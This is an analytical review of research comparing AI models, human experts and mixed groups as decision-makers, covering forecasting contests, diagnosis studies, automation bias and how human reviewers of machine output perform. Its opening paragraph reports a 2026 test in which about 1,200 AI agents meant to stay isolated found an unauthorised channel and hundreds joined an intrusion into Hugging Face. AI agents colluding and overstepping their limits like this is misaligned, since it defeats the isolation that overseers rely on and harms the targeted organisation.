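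Another possible rule is to keep models apart until each has made its own judgement. *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (Törnberg, 2026) recommends this for AI systems that review scientific papers, along with choosing reviewers from different operators and, where possible, different model families. The proposal still needs testing, and it works only if the models actually stay apart. Törnberg describes an OpenAI cybersecurity test in July 2026 in which about 1,200 AI agents that were supposed to work in isolation found an unauthorised way to communicate. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents joined an intrusion into the AI company Hugging Face's systems.

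### The missing human baseline

None of these correlations shows that people would do better. That would require comparing people's errors with models' errors on the same tasks, and most of the studies measured only the models.

On the three sets of items, Kohli gives an effective number of 4.0 to 5.8 for people, compared with 2.2 to 2.5 for the nine models. Li and colleagues found that their 32 models reproduced the range of human answers only about as accurately as two to four randomly selected people would. Both results suggest that people's errors are more varied than the models'.

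But both studies also used people's answers to decide what counted as right. Kohli counted an answer as correct if most of 100 people had chosen it. If 80 of them made the same logical mistake, their answer would be marked correct and the 20 who read carefully would be marked wrong. Because such a test cannot count a mistake as a human error when most people make it, people's errors will look less correlated than they are. Li and colleagues were trying to reproduce the full range of human opinion, and a large enough random sample of people will always do that well.

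Spiro compares the models' average correlation of 0.77 with a range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. The human range comes from a 2014 paper, not from people answering the same 568 questions. Surprising outcomes would also have raised the correlation between human forecasters on those questions, so the gap may be due as much to the questions as to the forecasters.

A fair comparison would need individual people and models to answer the same cases separately, with correct answers established independently of what either group believed. It would also need to account for cases that are hard for everyone. Without such a comparison, a correlation of 0.39 among models cannot show that replacing people with them makes decisions less robust.

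## Direct comparisons of human groups, AI models and mixed groups

The case for automating judgement is older than modern AI, and it rests on studies that compared people with statistical methods on the same cases. In his 1954 book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*, the psychologist Paul Meehl described two ways of predicting outcomes such as whether a prisoner will reoffend. In clinical prediction, an expert weighs the facts about a person mentally. In statistical prediction, a formula or table combines the facts, so the same facts always give the same answer. Meehl reviewed about twenty studies that compared the two, and in nearly all of them the formula did at least as well as the expert.

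Meehl argued that this is unsurprising. A formula gives each fact the weight that past cases justify. An expert has to judge the weights from memory, cannot apply them in exactly the same way every time, and often never learns how earlier cases turned out. An expert can therefore know which facts matter and still combine them badly.

In 2000 William Grove and colleagues published a meta-analysis of 136 studies that compared experts with formulas in predicting health and behaviour. On average, the formulas were about 10% more accurate. Depending on the method of analysis, formulas were clearly better in 33% to 47% of the studies and experts in 6% to 16%, with little difference in the rest. More experienced experts did not close the gap. Experts did relatively worse when the evidence included an interview, although many people would expect human judgement to be most useful there.

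These studies mostly compared a formula with individual experts, so they do not show that a formula outperforms a group. They also measured overall accuracy, which can treat a harmless false alarm and a missed cancer as equally bad.

Meehl also described a case in which an expert should overrule the formula. In his example, a formula correctly gives a man a 90% chance of going to the cinema tonight, but someone then learns that he has just broken his leg. The injury is too rare to appear in the formula, but anyone can see that he won't go. Exceptions like this are a good reason to think that people could prevent some rare severe failures. However, an expert who is free to overrule the formula also needs some way to tell real exceptions from imagined ones.

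### Inconsistent professionals

In *Noise* (2021), Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein collected evidence that professionals disagree far more than their employers realise. Executives at one insurance company expected two underwriters pricing the same case to differ by about 10%, but the median difference was 55%. In a study of American asylum cases randomly assigned to judges, one judge admitted 5% of applicants and another 88%. The same person's judgments also vary; when software developers estimated on two separate days how long the same task would take, their estimates differed by 71% on average.

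Kahneman and colleagues separate this scatter, which they call noise, from bias, the error that remains after averaging many judgements. The two add up in a simple way:

average squared error = bias² + noise²

By the diversity prediction identity, the average squared error of individual judgments equals their squared bias plus their variance. If underwriters set prices that are £10 too high on average, with a standard deviation of £20, their average squared error is 100 + 400 = 500. A formula with the same bias but no scatter would have an average squared error of 100. A company could get most of this improvement without the formula by averaging the prices of 20 independent underwriters, which would have a squared error of 120, but it would have to pay 20 people to price every policy.

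In 1970 the psychologist Lewis Goldberg built formulas that imitated how individual clinical psychologists diagnosed patients from a personality test. Most of the formulas were more accurate than the psychologists they imitated, because each applied the psychologist's reasoning without the lapses. But such a formula also keeps any mistaken belief the psychologist held consistently, and applies it to every patient.

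Removing scatter therefore improves average accuracy and makes the treatment of similar cases fairer, but it can make the remaining errors harder to correct. An asylum seeker with a good case who is refused by one judge might find a more sympathetic judge on appeal. If every judge used the same formula, and it was biased against people from the asylum seeker's country, the appeal would give the same result.

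### Doctors and models on the same cases

Modern AI models can deal with open questions that no simple formula could answer. Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025), in *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, compared models, physicians and mixtures of the two on 2,133 written medical cases. The physicians' 40,762 diagnoses came from the online platform that Barnett and colleagues had used for their study of pooled diagnoses. About 59% of the physicians were still in training. The five models were Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4, Mistral Large, Gemini Pro 1.0 and Llama 2 70B.

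Physicians could give one diagnosis or a ranked list, while each model had to name the five most likely. A program matched every answer to an entry in a standard medical vocabulary, so that "HIV disease" and "HIV infection" counted as the same diagnosis. It then gave points by rank, as Barnett and colleagues had done, and multiplied them by a weight assigned to the physician or model that made the diagnosis. Zöller and colleagues set the weights using a fifth of the cases and tested them on the rest. Each model had its own weight, but all the physicians shared one, because many had diagnosed only a few cases.

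Four of the five models did better than the average physician, and the five together outperformed 85% of physicians on the cases those physicians had attempted. Yet adding even one physician improved on the results of every individual model, and mixed groups did better than groups of only physicians or only models. Zöller and colleagues also found that replacing one physician in a group with either of the two best models improved the group's results.

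Mixed groups did well because physicians and models often missed different diagnoses. The right diagnosis was missing from a model's list in 34% to 54% of cases, depending on the model. An individual physician had listed it in 30% to 38% of those cases, usually in first place, and a group of five physicians had listed it in 55% to 65%. When both members of a pair were wrong, two models were also more likely than a physician and a model to have put the same wrong diagnosis first.

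The 85% figure comes from comparing the models with physicians working alone, who missed the right diagnosis in 49% of cases, partly because they could submit shorter lists. Five physicians together missed it in 22% of cases, compared with 34% for the best single model.

Combining the answers of physicians and models cannot recover a diagnosis that none of them named. The percentages imply that an individual physician and the best model both missed the diagnosis in about 24% of cases, compared with 17% if their misses had been unrelated, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.3. Even a group of five physicians and the best model both missed it in about 15% of cases, twice as many as if their errors had been independent.

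Editors chose the cases partly for their educational value, which may have excluded very simple and very difficult ones. Zöller and colleagues therefore regard the improvement as an upper limit on what to expect in practice. They did not examine whether the right diagnoses would have led to better treatment. The physicians also worked without seeing the models' answers, unlike someone who reviews a machine's recommendation.

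The models date from 2023 and 2024, so the exact percentages are a poor guide to current ones. A model that missed 10% of cases instead of 34% would leave physicians less to correct, and the remaining cases might be the ones that physicians also find hardest. They might then correct far fewer than 30% of them. Whether people still add something to a better model depends on how much their errors overlap with the model's, which researchers have to measure again for each generation of models.

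### Judging altered headlines

Zöller and colleagues did not report how often two physicians made the same mistake. Abels and Lenaerts (2025), in *Wisdom from Diversity*, made that comparison on a different task. People and 18 models judged whether news headlines were real or altered. Each altered headline swapped one demographic group for another, for example by changing "men more likely than women" to "women more likely than men". The true version was known in advance, so the correct answer did not depend on majority opinion.

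Abels and Lenaerts measured overlap with a number called the Q-statistic. For two judges, let *a* be the number of headlines that both got right and *b* the number that both got wrong. Let *c* and *d* be the numbers that only the first judge and only the second judge got right. Then:

*Q* = (*ab* − *cd*)/(*ab* + *cd*)

If two judges are both right on 50 headlines, both wrong on 20, and each right alone on 15, then *Q* = (1,000 − 225)/(1,000 + 225), or about 0.63. Unrelated errors would give a *Q* of 0. The ordinary correlation between their errors is about 0.34, so a *Q* value cannot be used directly in the formula for the effective number of judges.

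The average *Q* was 0.855 between models, 0.387 between people and 0.548 in mixed groups, so people's errors were more varied than the models', at least on these headlines. But the average person was right 55% of the time, barely better than guessing, while the models' accuracy ranged from 55.4% to 72.1%.

Whether variety made up for this depended on how Abels and Lenaerts combined the answers. They tried a plain average, a fixed weight for each member, and a method that could give members different weights for headlines about age, gender and ethnicity. The last method, called an ExpertiseTree, starts with one set of weights and splits the headlines by topic only if this improves the group's results. Someone who was good at spotting altered headlines about age but poor on ethnicity could then have a large say on the first topic and a small one on the second. These were the results for groups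 of eight:

| Members of the group | Plain average | Fixed weights | Weights by topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 61.1% | 67.1% | 74.9% |
| Randomly chosen models | 65.2% | 70.3% | 70.1% |
| Models with the best scores on a general knowledge test | 65.4% | 73.8% | 75.2% |
| People and randomly chosen models | 64.1% | 70.4% | 77.7% |
| People and the best-scoring models | 67.8% | 77.2% | 81.3% |

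Weighting by topic raised the human groups from 67.1% to 74.9% but barely helped randomly chosen models, which had fewer individual strengths to exploit. With this method, small groups of models beat small groups of people, but larger human groups overtook them. The mixed groups did best.

With simple averaging, however, a mixed group containing randomly chosen models did worse than models alone, so Abels and Lenaerts' conclusion that mixed groups did better under both simple and weighted averaging holds only for some selections of models. Weighted averaging also requires past cases with known answers to learn the weights, and some organisations, such as hiring committees, seldom have them.

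Abels and Lenaerts also looked for bias by comparing how readily judges believed good or bad news about different groups. All the models showed some bias, especially on ethnicity, where they tended to find good news about White people more believable than good news about African Americans. On altered headlines about gender, only a minority of models had a statistically significant bias, but the models' plain average did. Abels and Lenaerts say that averaging made the bias worse in this case.

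The size of the bias barely changed, though. The models' individual gaps on those headlines average about 0.11 in favour of women, the same as the group's gap. Averaging removed the scatter that had hidden the bias in individual models, as a consistent formula would. This can still do harm if an organisation acts on every answer above a cut-off, because the shared bias will then decide more of the close cases. In mixed groups with the best-scoring models, weighting by topic instead of plain averaging reduced the largest ethnic gap from 0.23 to 0.04. These results come from one dataset and older models, but they suggest that who is in a group and how their answers are combined can matter more than the group's size.

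### Forecasting

Testing AI models on future events ensures that the answers are not in their training data. In 2024 Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues compared the median forecast of twelve models with that of 925 people on 31 yes-or-no questions. The two medians did not differ significantly in accuracy, but 31 questions are too few to rule out a real difference. In a second experiment, two models forecast more accurately after seeing the human median, but averaging the human and machine forecasts was more accurate still. This is further evidence that keeping judgements separate before combining them can preserve useful information.

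Later contests compared AI systems with a stronger group, superforecasters, who have exceptionally good forecasting records. ForecastBench, a continuing test run by a non-profit organisation, uses questions about published data, such as share prices, and questions from prediction markets and forecasting websites. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* reported that superforecasters still led on both kinds after ForecastBench adopted a new scoring scale in March 2026. That summer, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. One system, made by the company Cassi AI, ranked above the superforecasters' median on the market questions.

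The human forecasts in this comparison date from 2024. The institute, which runs the test, estimates statistically how the same forecasters would have done on later questions, and it acknowledges that these estimates become less reliable over time. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* adds that the superforecasters had worked largely alone and seldom updated their forecasts, whereas they normally discuss questions in teams. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has an interest in the outcome, but the objection is fair because the test compared elaborate AI systems, some of which combine several models, with people who were not using their usual methods.

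Forecasters on ForecastBench could see market prices, which is a more serious problem for the question of diversity. Dominus (2026) calculated that 442 of the 527 forecasters tested by August had done worse than the price they received with the question. None, including Cassi AI's system and the superforecasters, had beaten it by more than chance could explain. A market price pools the judgements of many traders, so a system that relies on it is partly using a crowd. If such systems replaced the traders, the systems would lose some of the information that had made them accurate.

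Relying on the market price also means sharing the market's mistakes. Good Judgment cites March 2023, when Silicon Valley Bank collapsed and traders concluded that the US central bank would stop raising interest rates. Superforecasters hardly changed their forecasts, and they were right. This is one episode chosen by an interested party, but it shows a kind of independence that a forecaster who copies the market would lack.

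Live contests compare AI forecasts with up-to-date human ones. In September 2026 an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth. According to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, the winner's developer had spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on the program. The cup covers only about four months, and its human entrants are not necessarily the best in the world. Entrants also score more the longer their forecasts stay close to the truth, which probably helps a program that can update its forecasts at any hour. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with an AI company, compares such wins to exhibition matches.

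A stricter contest compares ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the professionals led by 0.26 points per question, too small a margin to distinguish from chance. They had led by about 20 points in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026. According to Metaculus, the spring contest had 173 bots and 297 scored questions. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot. A team of all 274 bots in the summer contest trailed the professionals by about 12 points, so adding many weaker bots made the bot team much worse.

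The best AI systems are now about as accurate as the best people on short-term questions of this kind. But an organisation choosing between policies often needs to know what would happen under each one. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* notes that AI systems did significantly worse on such conditional questions when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. Researchers do not yet know whether the recent progress extends to conditional questions.

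### When a weaker judge still helps

As models improve, the person in a mixed group will often be the weaker judge. A little algebra shows when that person should still have a say. Suppose a model and a person both estimate a number without any constant bias. Let *M* and *H* be the standard deviations of the model's and the person's errors, and let *r* be the correlation between them. If the person gets a share *w* of the combined estimate and the model gets the rest, the average squared error is:

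*w*²*H*² + (1 − *w*)²*M*² + 2*w*(1 − *w*)*rMH*

The value of *w* that makes this as small as possible is:

*w* = (*M*² − *rMH*)/(*M*² + *H*² − 2*rMH*)

The top of the fraction is positive only when *r* is less than *M*/*H*, so below that limit the person deserves some weight, however inaccurate they are. The weight is zero at the limit and negative above it, which means moving the answer away from the person's. A negative weight would work only if the organisation knew *r* very precisely, so in practice it should use zero.

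If the model's typical error is 10 and the person's is 20, the results are as follows:

| Correlation between their errors | Best weight for the person | Typical error of the combination |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 8.9 |
| 0.3 | 11% | 9.8 |
| 0.5 | 0% | 10.0 |

A person whose errors are twice as large as a model's but independent of them can reduce the model's typical error by about 11% when their estimates are combined. Averaging the model with a second, equally accurate model would reduce it by only about 5% if the two models' errors had a correlation of 0.8. But if the person's errors have a correlation of 0.3 with the first model's, adding the second model helps more. A person who sees the model's answer before judging may lose much of the independence that made their opinion useful.

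The weight also matters, since giving the independent person the same weight as the model would raise the typical error from 10 to 11.2. Plain averaging helps only if the independent person's typical error is less than about 1.7 times the model's. This may be why mixed groups with randomly chosen models did worse than models alone when Abels and Lenaerts took plain averages, but not when they used weights.

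The average of a group's estimates can deserve more weight than any one member's estimate. Suppose a model has a typical error of 10 and ten people each have a typical error of 20. The people's errors have a correlation of 0.3 with one another and are uncorrelated with the model's. Their average then has a typical error of about 12.2 and should get 40% of the weight, which reduces the combined error to 7.7. As models become more accurate, people's errors must be less correlated with the model's for their estimates to help. If people's typical error is ten times the model's, a correlation of 0.1 between their errors and the model's is enough to make their estimates useless in this calculation.

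Adding a less accurate judge is less likely to improve a yes-or-no decision. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time and a person 60%, independently of the model and of how hard the case is. When they disagree, the model is more likely to be right, so the person's opinion should never change the answer. The odds that the model is right start at nine to one, and each independent person who disagrees reduces them by a factor of 1.5, so overruling the model would take six people who all disagree with it. A single reviewer can still help by recognising cases in which the model is likely to be wrong, such as when someone has a broken leg that the model doesn't know about, but a yes or no alone doesn't convey that knowledge.

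All these weights depend on how often the model fails badly. Suppose the same model has a typical error of 10 in 99 cases out of 100 but is wrong by 200 in the remaining case. Its average squared error rises from 100 to 499, and the best fixed weight for the independent person rises from 20% to about 56%. But a test of 50 cases would contain no severe failure about 60% of the time, and an organisation relying on such a test would choose 20%.

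The higher weight raises the combination's typical error from 8.9 to about 12 in ordinary cases, but reduces the model's contribution to the error from 160 to about 89 in the rare bad case. An organisation might accept that loss of everyday accuracy if it could survive an error of 89 but not one of 160.

A fixed weight is also a crude defence, because it gives the person too much influence in ordinary cases and too little in the bad case. Zöller and colleagues mention an alternative in which a physician and a group of models first diagnose the patient separately, and a second physician steps in only if they disagree. This adds human effort where it is most likely to matter, but it cannot catch a mistake that the first physician and the models share.

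## Experiments on people who review machine decisions

In Zöller and colleagues' study, physicians and models judged each case separately, and a formula combined their answers. Organisations more often show a person the machine's answer and ask them to approve or change it. Reviewers can correct the machine's errors but can also replace right answers with wrong ones.

### When review improves accuracy

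Suppose a machine makes yes-or-no decisions and errs in a share *e* of cases. A reviewer corrects a share *h* of its errors and spoils a share *f* of its right answers. The error rate after review is then:

*e*(1 − *h*) + (1 − *e*)*f*

This is lower than *e* only if the reviewer corrects more answers than they spoil, that is, if *eh* is greater than (1 − *e*)*f*.

If the machine errs in 100 of 1,000 cases and the reviewer corrects half of those errors, the review improves accuracy only if the reviewer wrongly changes fewer than 50 of the 900 correct answers, or 5.6%. If the machine errs in only ten cases and the reviewer again corrects half, the reviewer must wrongly change fewer than five of the 990 correct answers, or about 0.5%.

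A reviewer who improves one machine's decisions can therefore worsen those of a more accurate machine. Someone who corrects half of the errors and changes 3% of the right answers to wrong ones will reduce an error rate of 10% to 7.7%, but will raise an error rate of 1% to about 3.5%.

It is hard to find out whether a particular reviewer helps. A count of overrides includes both corrections and changes that made a right answer wrong, so an organisation also needs to know which decisions were right. If the machine errs 1% of the time, 10,000 decisions will contain about 100 errors, which is only enough to estimate *h* to within about ten percentage points.

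### Weighting errors by harm

Review can still be worthwhile when it lowers average accuracy, if the errors it corrects are worse than the ones it introduces. Let *C* be the average harm from a machine error the reviewer corrects, and *c* the average harm from an answer the reviewer spoils. Review reduces total harm if *ehC* is greater than (1 − *e*)*fc*. For the reviewer who raised the error rate from 1% to 3.5%, this requires *C* to be at least six times *c*.

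That reviewer's value also depends on which errors they catch. Suppose nine of the machine's ten errors cost £100 each and the tenth costs £10,000, for a total of £10,900. The reviewer also changes about 30 right answers to wrong ones, at a cost of £100 each. If they have an even chance of catching each error, the expected total falls to about £8,400. But if they always catch five of the £100 errors and never the £10,000 one, it rises to about £13,400. The values of *h* and *f* are the same in both cases, so average accuracy would not show the difference.

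Some severe errors are easy to see, such as an invoice for a £10,000 office chair. Others happen because a case is unlike anything the machine or the reviewer has seen before. Reviewers can also cause severe harm, for example by switching off a working fire alarm. Whether review protects against rare severe failures therefore depends on how often reviewers catch them and how often they cause them, and few experiments measure either.

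### Average results of working with AI

The 2024 finding about combinations of people and AI, mentioned earlier, comes from *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, a meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone. They collected 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input, so most of this evidence concerns something close to review.

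The researchers measured differences with Hedges' *g*, which is roughly the gap between two averages divided by the standard deviation of the scores. Combinations of people and AI did better than people alone, with a *g* of 0.64. If scores follow bell curves, a randomly chosen person working with AI would outperform a randomly chosen person working alone about 67% of the time. But the combinations did worse than whichever of people or AI did better alone, with a *g* of −0.23. On the same assumption, the combinations would win that comparison only about 44% of the time.

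The result depended on who was better to begin with. Where people outperformed the AI, the combination did better than either (*g* = 0.46). Where the AI outperformed people, the combination did worse than the AI alone (*g* = −0.54). Two tasks from the same experiment show the pattern, because the AI was equally accurate on both:

| Task | AI alone | People alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
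| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Classifying pictures of birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

On the hotel reviews, people changed more of the AI's answers from right to wrong than from wrong to right, a net loss of four correct answers in every 100. On the birds, they made a net gain of 17 in every 100, so they must have corrected at least 17 of the AI's 27 errors per 100 cases, or 63%. Malone's explanation, in MIT Sloan's *When humans and AI work best together*, is that people who are better at a task are probably also better at knowing when to trust the AI. This is plausible, but it means that review works best on tasks people already do well, which an organisation has the least reason to automate.

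The better of the two is a demanding standard, because an organisation may not know in advance which one is better, and choosing after seeing the results favours whichever happened to do well in that experiment. According to *Confirmation bias* (2025), the meta-analysis found no overall effect in either direction among studies from 2022 and 2023. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) objects that the experiments gave people too little opportunity to learn how to work with the AI. A radiologist who has used the same system for a year may know its weaknesses better than a volunteer who first used it ten minutes ago.

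These experiments also provide little evidence about rare severe failures, because each estimated accuracy from only 15 to 500 images.

A second meta-analysis by the same researchers (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026, in *AutoAnalysis*) covers generative AI, which produces text, images or computer code. It combined 1,955 results from 420 papers and had almost no overlap with the earlier set. People working with AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than whichever performed better alone, the people or the AI (*g* = −0.35). The second comparison uses only 171 results, because few of the experiments had tested the AI by itself. Without the outlying experiments, that gap shrank to −0.20.

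In the earlier meta-analysis, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone when choosing between fixed options. They seemed to do slightly better when creating something, which gave some hope for generative AI, although that gain could have been due to chance. The newer results show no such advantage on average. Results were better when people and AI handled different parts of a task, which is different from having one check the other, but the researchers caution that this comparison does not prove cause and effect.

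AI agents searched for the papers, read them and extracted the numbers for the second meta-analysis. Vaccaro and colleagues checked only 30 papers at each stage. A model from another developer checked further samples of 30, but Vaccaro and colleagues acknowledge that this model might share some of the first models' errors. The results agree with those from 2024, which people compiled, so a large mistake is less likely.

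Reviewers can fail by rejecting good advice as well as by accepting bad advice. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians diagnosed written cases, some with access to a language model. The typical score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Yet the model working alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without access.

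### Automation bias and cognitive surrender

*The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* distinguishes two kinds of error that automation bias leads to. People commit an error of commission when they follow wrong advice despite having evidence against it, as when a radiologist marks a healthy scan as cancerous because the software did. They commit an error of omission when they fail to act because the machine did not prompt them, as when a radiologist overlooks a tumour because the software did not highlight it.

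Experienced reviewers catch more of a machine's errors, but they still miss many. In a 2023 experiment by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues, radiologists rated mammograms after seeing a suggestion that they believed came from an AI. The least experienced rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced rated about 82% and 46% correctly.

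*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of research on medical education, reports a similar pattern in a simulated study of 223 health professionals. Correct advice greatly improved their decisions, but wrong advice made them less accurate than having no advice. The review adds that people defer more when an answer is harder to check. Reviewers are therefore likely to be least independent on the cases that most need careful review.

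In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's output with minimal scrutiny instead of using one's own intuition or reasoning. They tested it in three experiments with 1,372 people, using puzzles adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test. In a well-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5 cents.

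The experimenters controlled whether the AI gave right or wrong answers. According to Winsome Marketing's summary of the study, accuracy rose 25 percentage points above the baseline when the AI was right and fell 15 points below it when the AI was wrong. The Next Web's *Wharton researchers coined ‘cognitive surrender’* reports that participants accepted wrong answers 80% of the time. In their later experiments, Shaw and Nave found that time pressure and rewards changed how well people did overall, but a faulty AI made them less accurate either way. People who trusted AI more, or who enjoyed hard thinking less, surrendered more.

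Surrender can be sensible if the goal is average accuracy. If using the AI raises accuracy by 25 points when it is right and lowers it by 15 when it is wrong, it improves average accuracy as long as it is right more than 37.5% of the time. But a reviewer's job is to catch the AI's errors. If reviewers accepted 80% of wrong answers and corrected the rest, *h* would be 20%. With a machine that errs in one case in ten, they could then spoil at most 2.2% of its right answers without making overall accuracy worse than the machine's alone.

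An unsure reviewer can say so and pass the case to someone else. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports that people are less likely to admit they don't know when they have advice from an AI, even when the advice is wrong and they have an incentive to be accurate. An institution that relies on reviewers to refer difficult cases upwards might therefore get fewer referrals after it introduces AI.

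### Loss of skill

In her 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described a problem for people who supervise automated industrial processes. Designers automate what they can and leave an operator to take over when something goes wrong. Taking over during a fault requires more skill than routine work, but the better the automation is, the less practice the operator gets and the less prepared they will be.

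A better machine has a smaller *e*, so reviewers need a higher *h* or a lower *f* to remain useful. Loss of practice would lower *h* and raise *f*. An organisation's reviewers could therefore go from useful to harmful without any change in its procedures.

There is still little direct evidence that professionals lose skill after using AI. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, found only one study that measured it. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues examined colonoscopies at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help doctors find adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. They counted only colonoscopies done without the AI. The 19 experienced doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 colonoscopies in the three months before the AI was introduced, and in 22.4% of 648 in the three months after.

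That is a fall of about a fifth in something that matters to patients. But nobody assigned the procedures at random, so the fall may have come from the season or from differences in which patients were examined without AI after its introduction. Three months is also a short time for experienced doctors to lose a skill. They might instead have become less attentive whenever the AI was off, which would be easier to reverse.

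AI might also help people learn. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, compared doctors who had trained with similar software with doctors who had trained conventionally, and concluded that the software improved the quality of trainees' later colonoscopies. This evidence is even weaker than the Polish study, because it covers only six doctors, who were not randomly assigned. The two studies don't settle whether AI mainly erodes skill or helps build it, and the answer could differ between beginners and experts.

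Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, apply Bainbridge's argument to AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with little direction. They argue that "oversight degrades the overseer" because a person who supervises an agent has fewer chances to practice looking for evidence and working through problems, the skills that supervision requires. Having to approve a long series of actions makes this worse.

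Mitchell and colleagues also describe the risk of a feedback loop that could arise without anyone intending it, though they do not measure it. Developers often train models on people's approval. A tired reviewer may approve a plan because it is fluent and confident, and training then makes the model more likely to write such plans. These are even easier to approve without thinking, so the next round of approvals is a less reliable sign of a good plan.

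Their proposed remedies include asking reviewers to record their own view before they see the machine's output, regular practice without AI, and giving the job to people who do not benefit from approving the output. They also suggest planting known errors to see whether reviewers notice them, which would give a direct estimate of *h* without waiting for thousands of real decisions. But reviewers who know about the planted errors might look harder than usual, and a test with obvious errors would reveal little about how well reviewers catch subtle ones.

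They consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that someone using a search engine judges a page it has found, while someone supervising an agent has to follow a changing plan and authorise the agent's actions. They also consider the objection that better explanations will solve the problem, and answer that people seldom study explanations closely and may lack the skill to judge them.

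The paper makes a good case for testing reviewers, but its evidence doesn't fully support its slogan. Much of that evidence comes from personal accounts and short studies of people using AI for their own work, such as writing essays. Interviews can suggest how reliance grows. In *Surrendering and Reclaiming Judgment* (2026), two software engineering students who got stuck turned to the AI even more, and felt ashamed of doing so. But to show that oversight itself degrades people, researchers would need to follow reviewers over time and compare them with similar people who kept doing the work themselves.

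### Judging separately before comparing answers

If seeing the machine's answer distorts people's judgement, an organisation can ask for their judgement first. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) studies a simple version of the procedure that Zöller and colleagues mentioned. In this version, one person and a machine judge separately, and a second person decides only if they disagree.

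In a yes-or-no decision, the machine's answer stands unless both people reject it. Suppose each person is right with probability *p*, independently of the other and of the machine. Together they correct a share *h* = *p*² of the machine's errors and overturn a share *f* = (1 − *p*)² of its right answers. If each is right 70% of the time, *h* is 49% and *f* is 9%. The tree is then more accurate than the machine alone if the machine is right less than about 84.5% of the time.

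Berger and colleagues applied the procedure to existing records of decisions by people and machines in six sets of cases, covering skin cancer, altered videos, political forecasts and predictions of whether offenders would be arrested again. In all six, the procedure was more accurate than a majority vote of three people, by 2.3 to 10.4 percentage points. It also used 28% to 44% fewer human judgements, because the second person was often unnecessary.

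But the machine alone was more accurate than the tree in all six sets. In five of them, people's answers were more similar to each other's than to the machine's. When two people disagreed with the machine, they had often made the same mistake, so their agreement was weaker evidence against it than the formula implies.

An organisation can also adjust the tree according to which error does more harm. A machine that estimates the probability of cancer needs a cut-off above which it answers "cancer". At the lowest cut-off, the machine answers "cancer" every time, so both people must answer "healthy" to overrule it. If each person is right 70% of the time, they miss only 9% of cancers but raise a false alarm for 51% of healthy patients. If the machine always answers "healthy", they miss 51% of cancers and raise a false alarm for 9% of healthy patients. Cut-offs between these extremes give results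 in between. On these six sets, though, using the machine without people and adjusting its cut-off gave a better balance of errors than adjusting the tree.

Many organisations cannot let a machine decide alone, because the law or their own rules require a person to approve the decision. For them, the useful comparison is between the tree and a person who receives the machine's advice. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) made this comparison with more than 41,000 decisions from ten sets of cases. The tree was more accurate in all ten, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points and by about 4.5 points overall, though in four of the sets the true difference could have been zero. The tree was usually more accurate even when the AI's advice came with an explanation.

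People who received advice were poor at telling when to take it. When the AI disagreed with them and was right, they adopted its answer only 34% of the time. When it disagreed and was wrong, they kept their own answer 80% of the time, so they adopted the wrong one 20% of the time. Signal detection theory, a way of studying how people tell real signals from noise, separates two reasons for this. If *z* converts a percentage into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve, the ability to tell good advice from bad is:

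*d′* = *z*(34%) − *z*(20%) ≈ 0.43

A *d′* of zero would mean no ability to tell good advice from bad, and someone who took 84% of good advice and 16% of bad advice would have a *d′* of about 2. The second measure, response bias, is minus one half of the sum of the same two *z* values, which is about 0.63 in these experiments. A positive number means people tend to reject advice whether it is good or bad. These figures are calculated from averages, and the results varied between the ten sets.

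In the tree, the second person had no earlier answer to defend and did not know the AI's answer. When the AI was right, that person agreed with it 71% of the time.

Timing probably explains why this stubbornness can coexist with cognitive surrender. In six of the ten sets, people had judged the same cases without AI before they received its advice, whereas Shaw and Nave's participants could consult the AI while they were still thinking. People may hold on to an answer they have already given but readily adopt one that spares them the effort of finding their own. If so, asking reviewers to answer before they see the AI's advice would reduce surrender but make them ignore more good advice, unless a second person settles the disagreements.

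The tree was 10.4 percentage points more accurate than people with advice when the AI was right, but 11.9 points less accurate when the AI was wrong. The tree did better overall because the AI was right in 77% of cases. Giving people advice would be safer if uncaught AI mistakes were two or three times as harmful as other mistakes, depending on which of Berger and colleagues' figures are used.

The difference grows if the machine breaks down or an attacker takes control of it. The table shows the expected accuracy of five arrangements, assuming that each person is right 70% of the time, all judgements are independent, and people still follow advice at the average rates given above.

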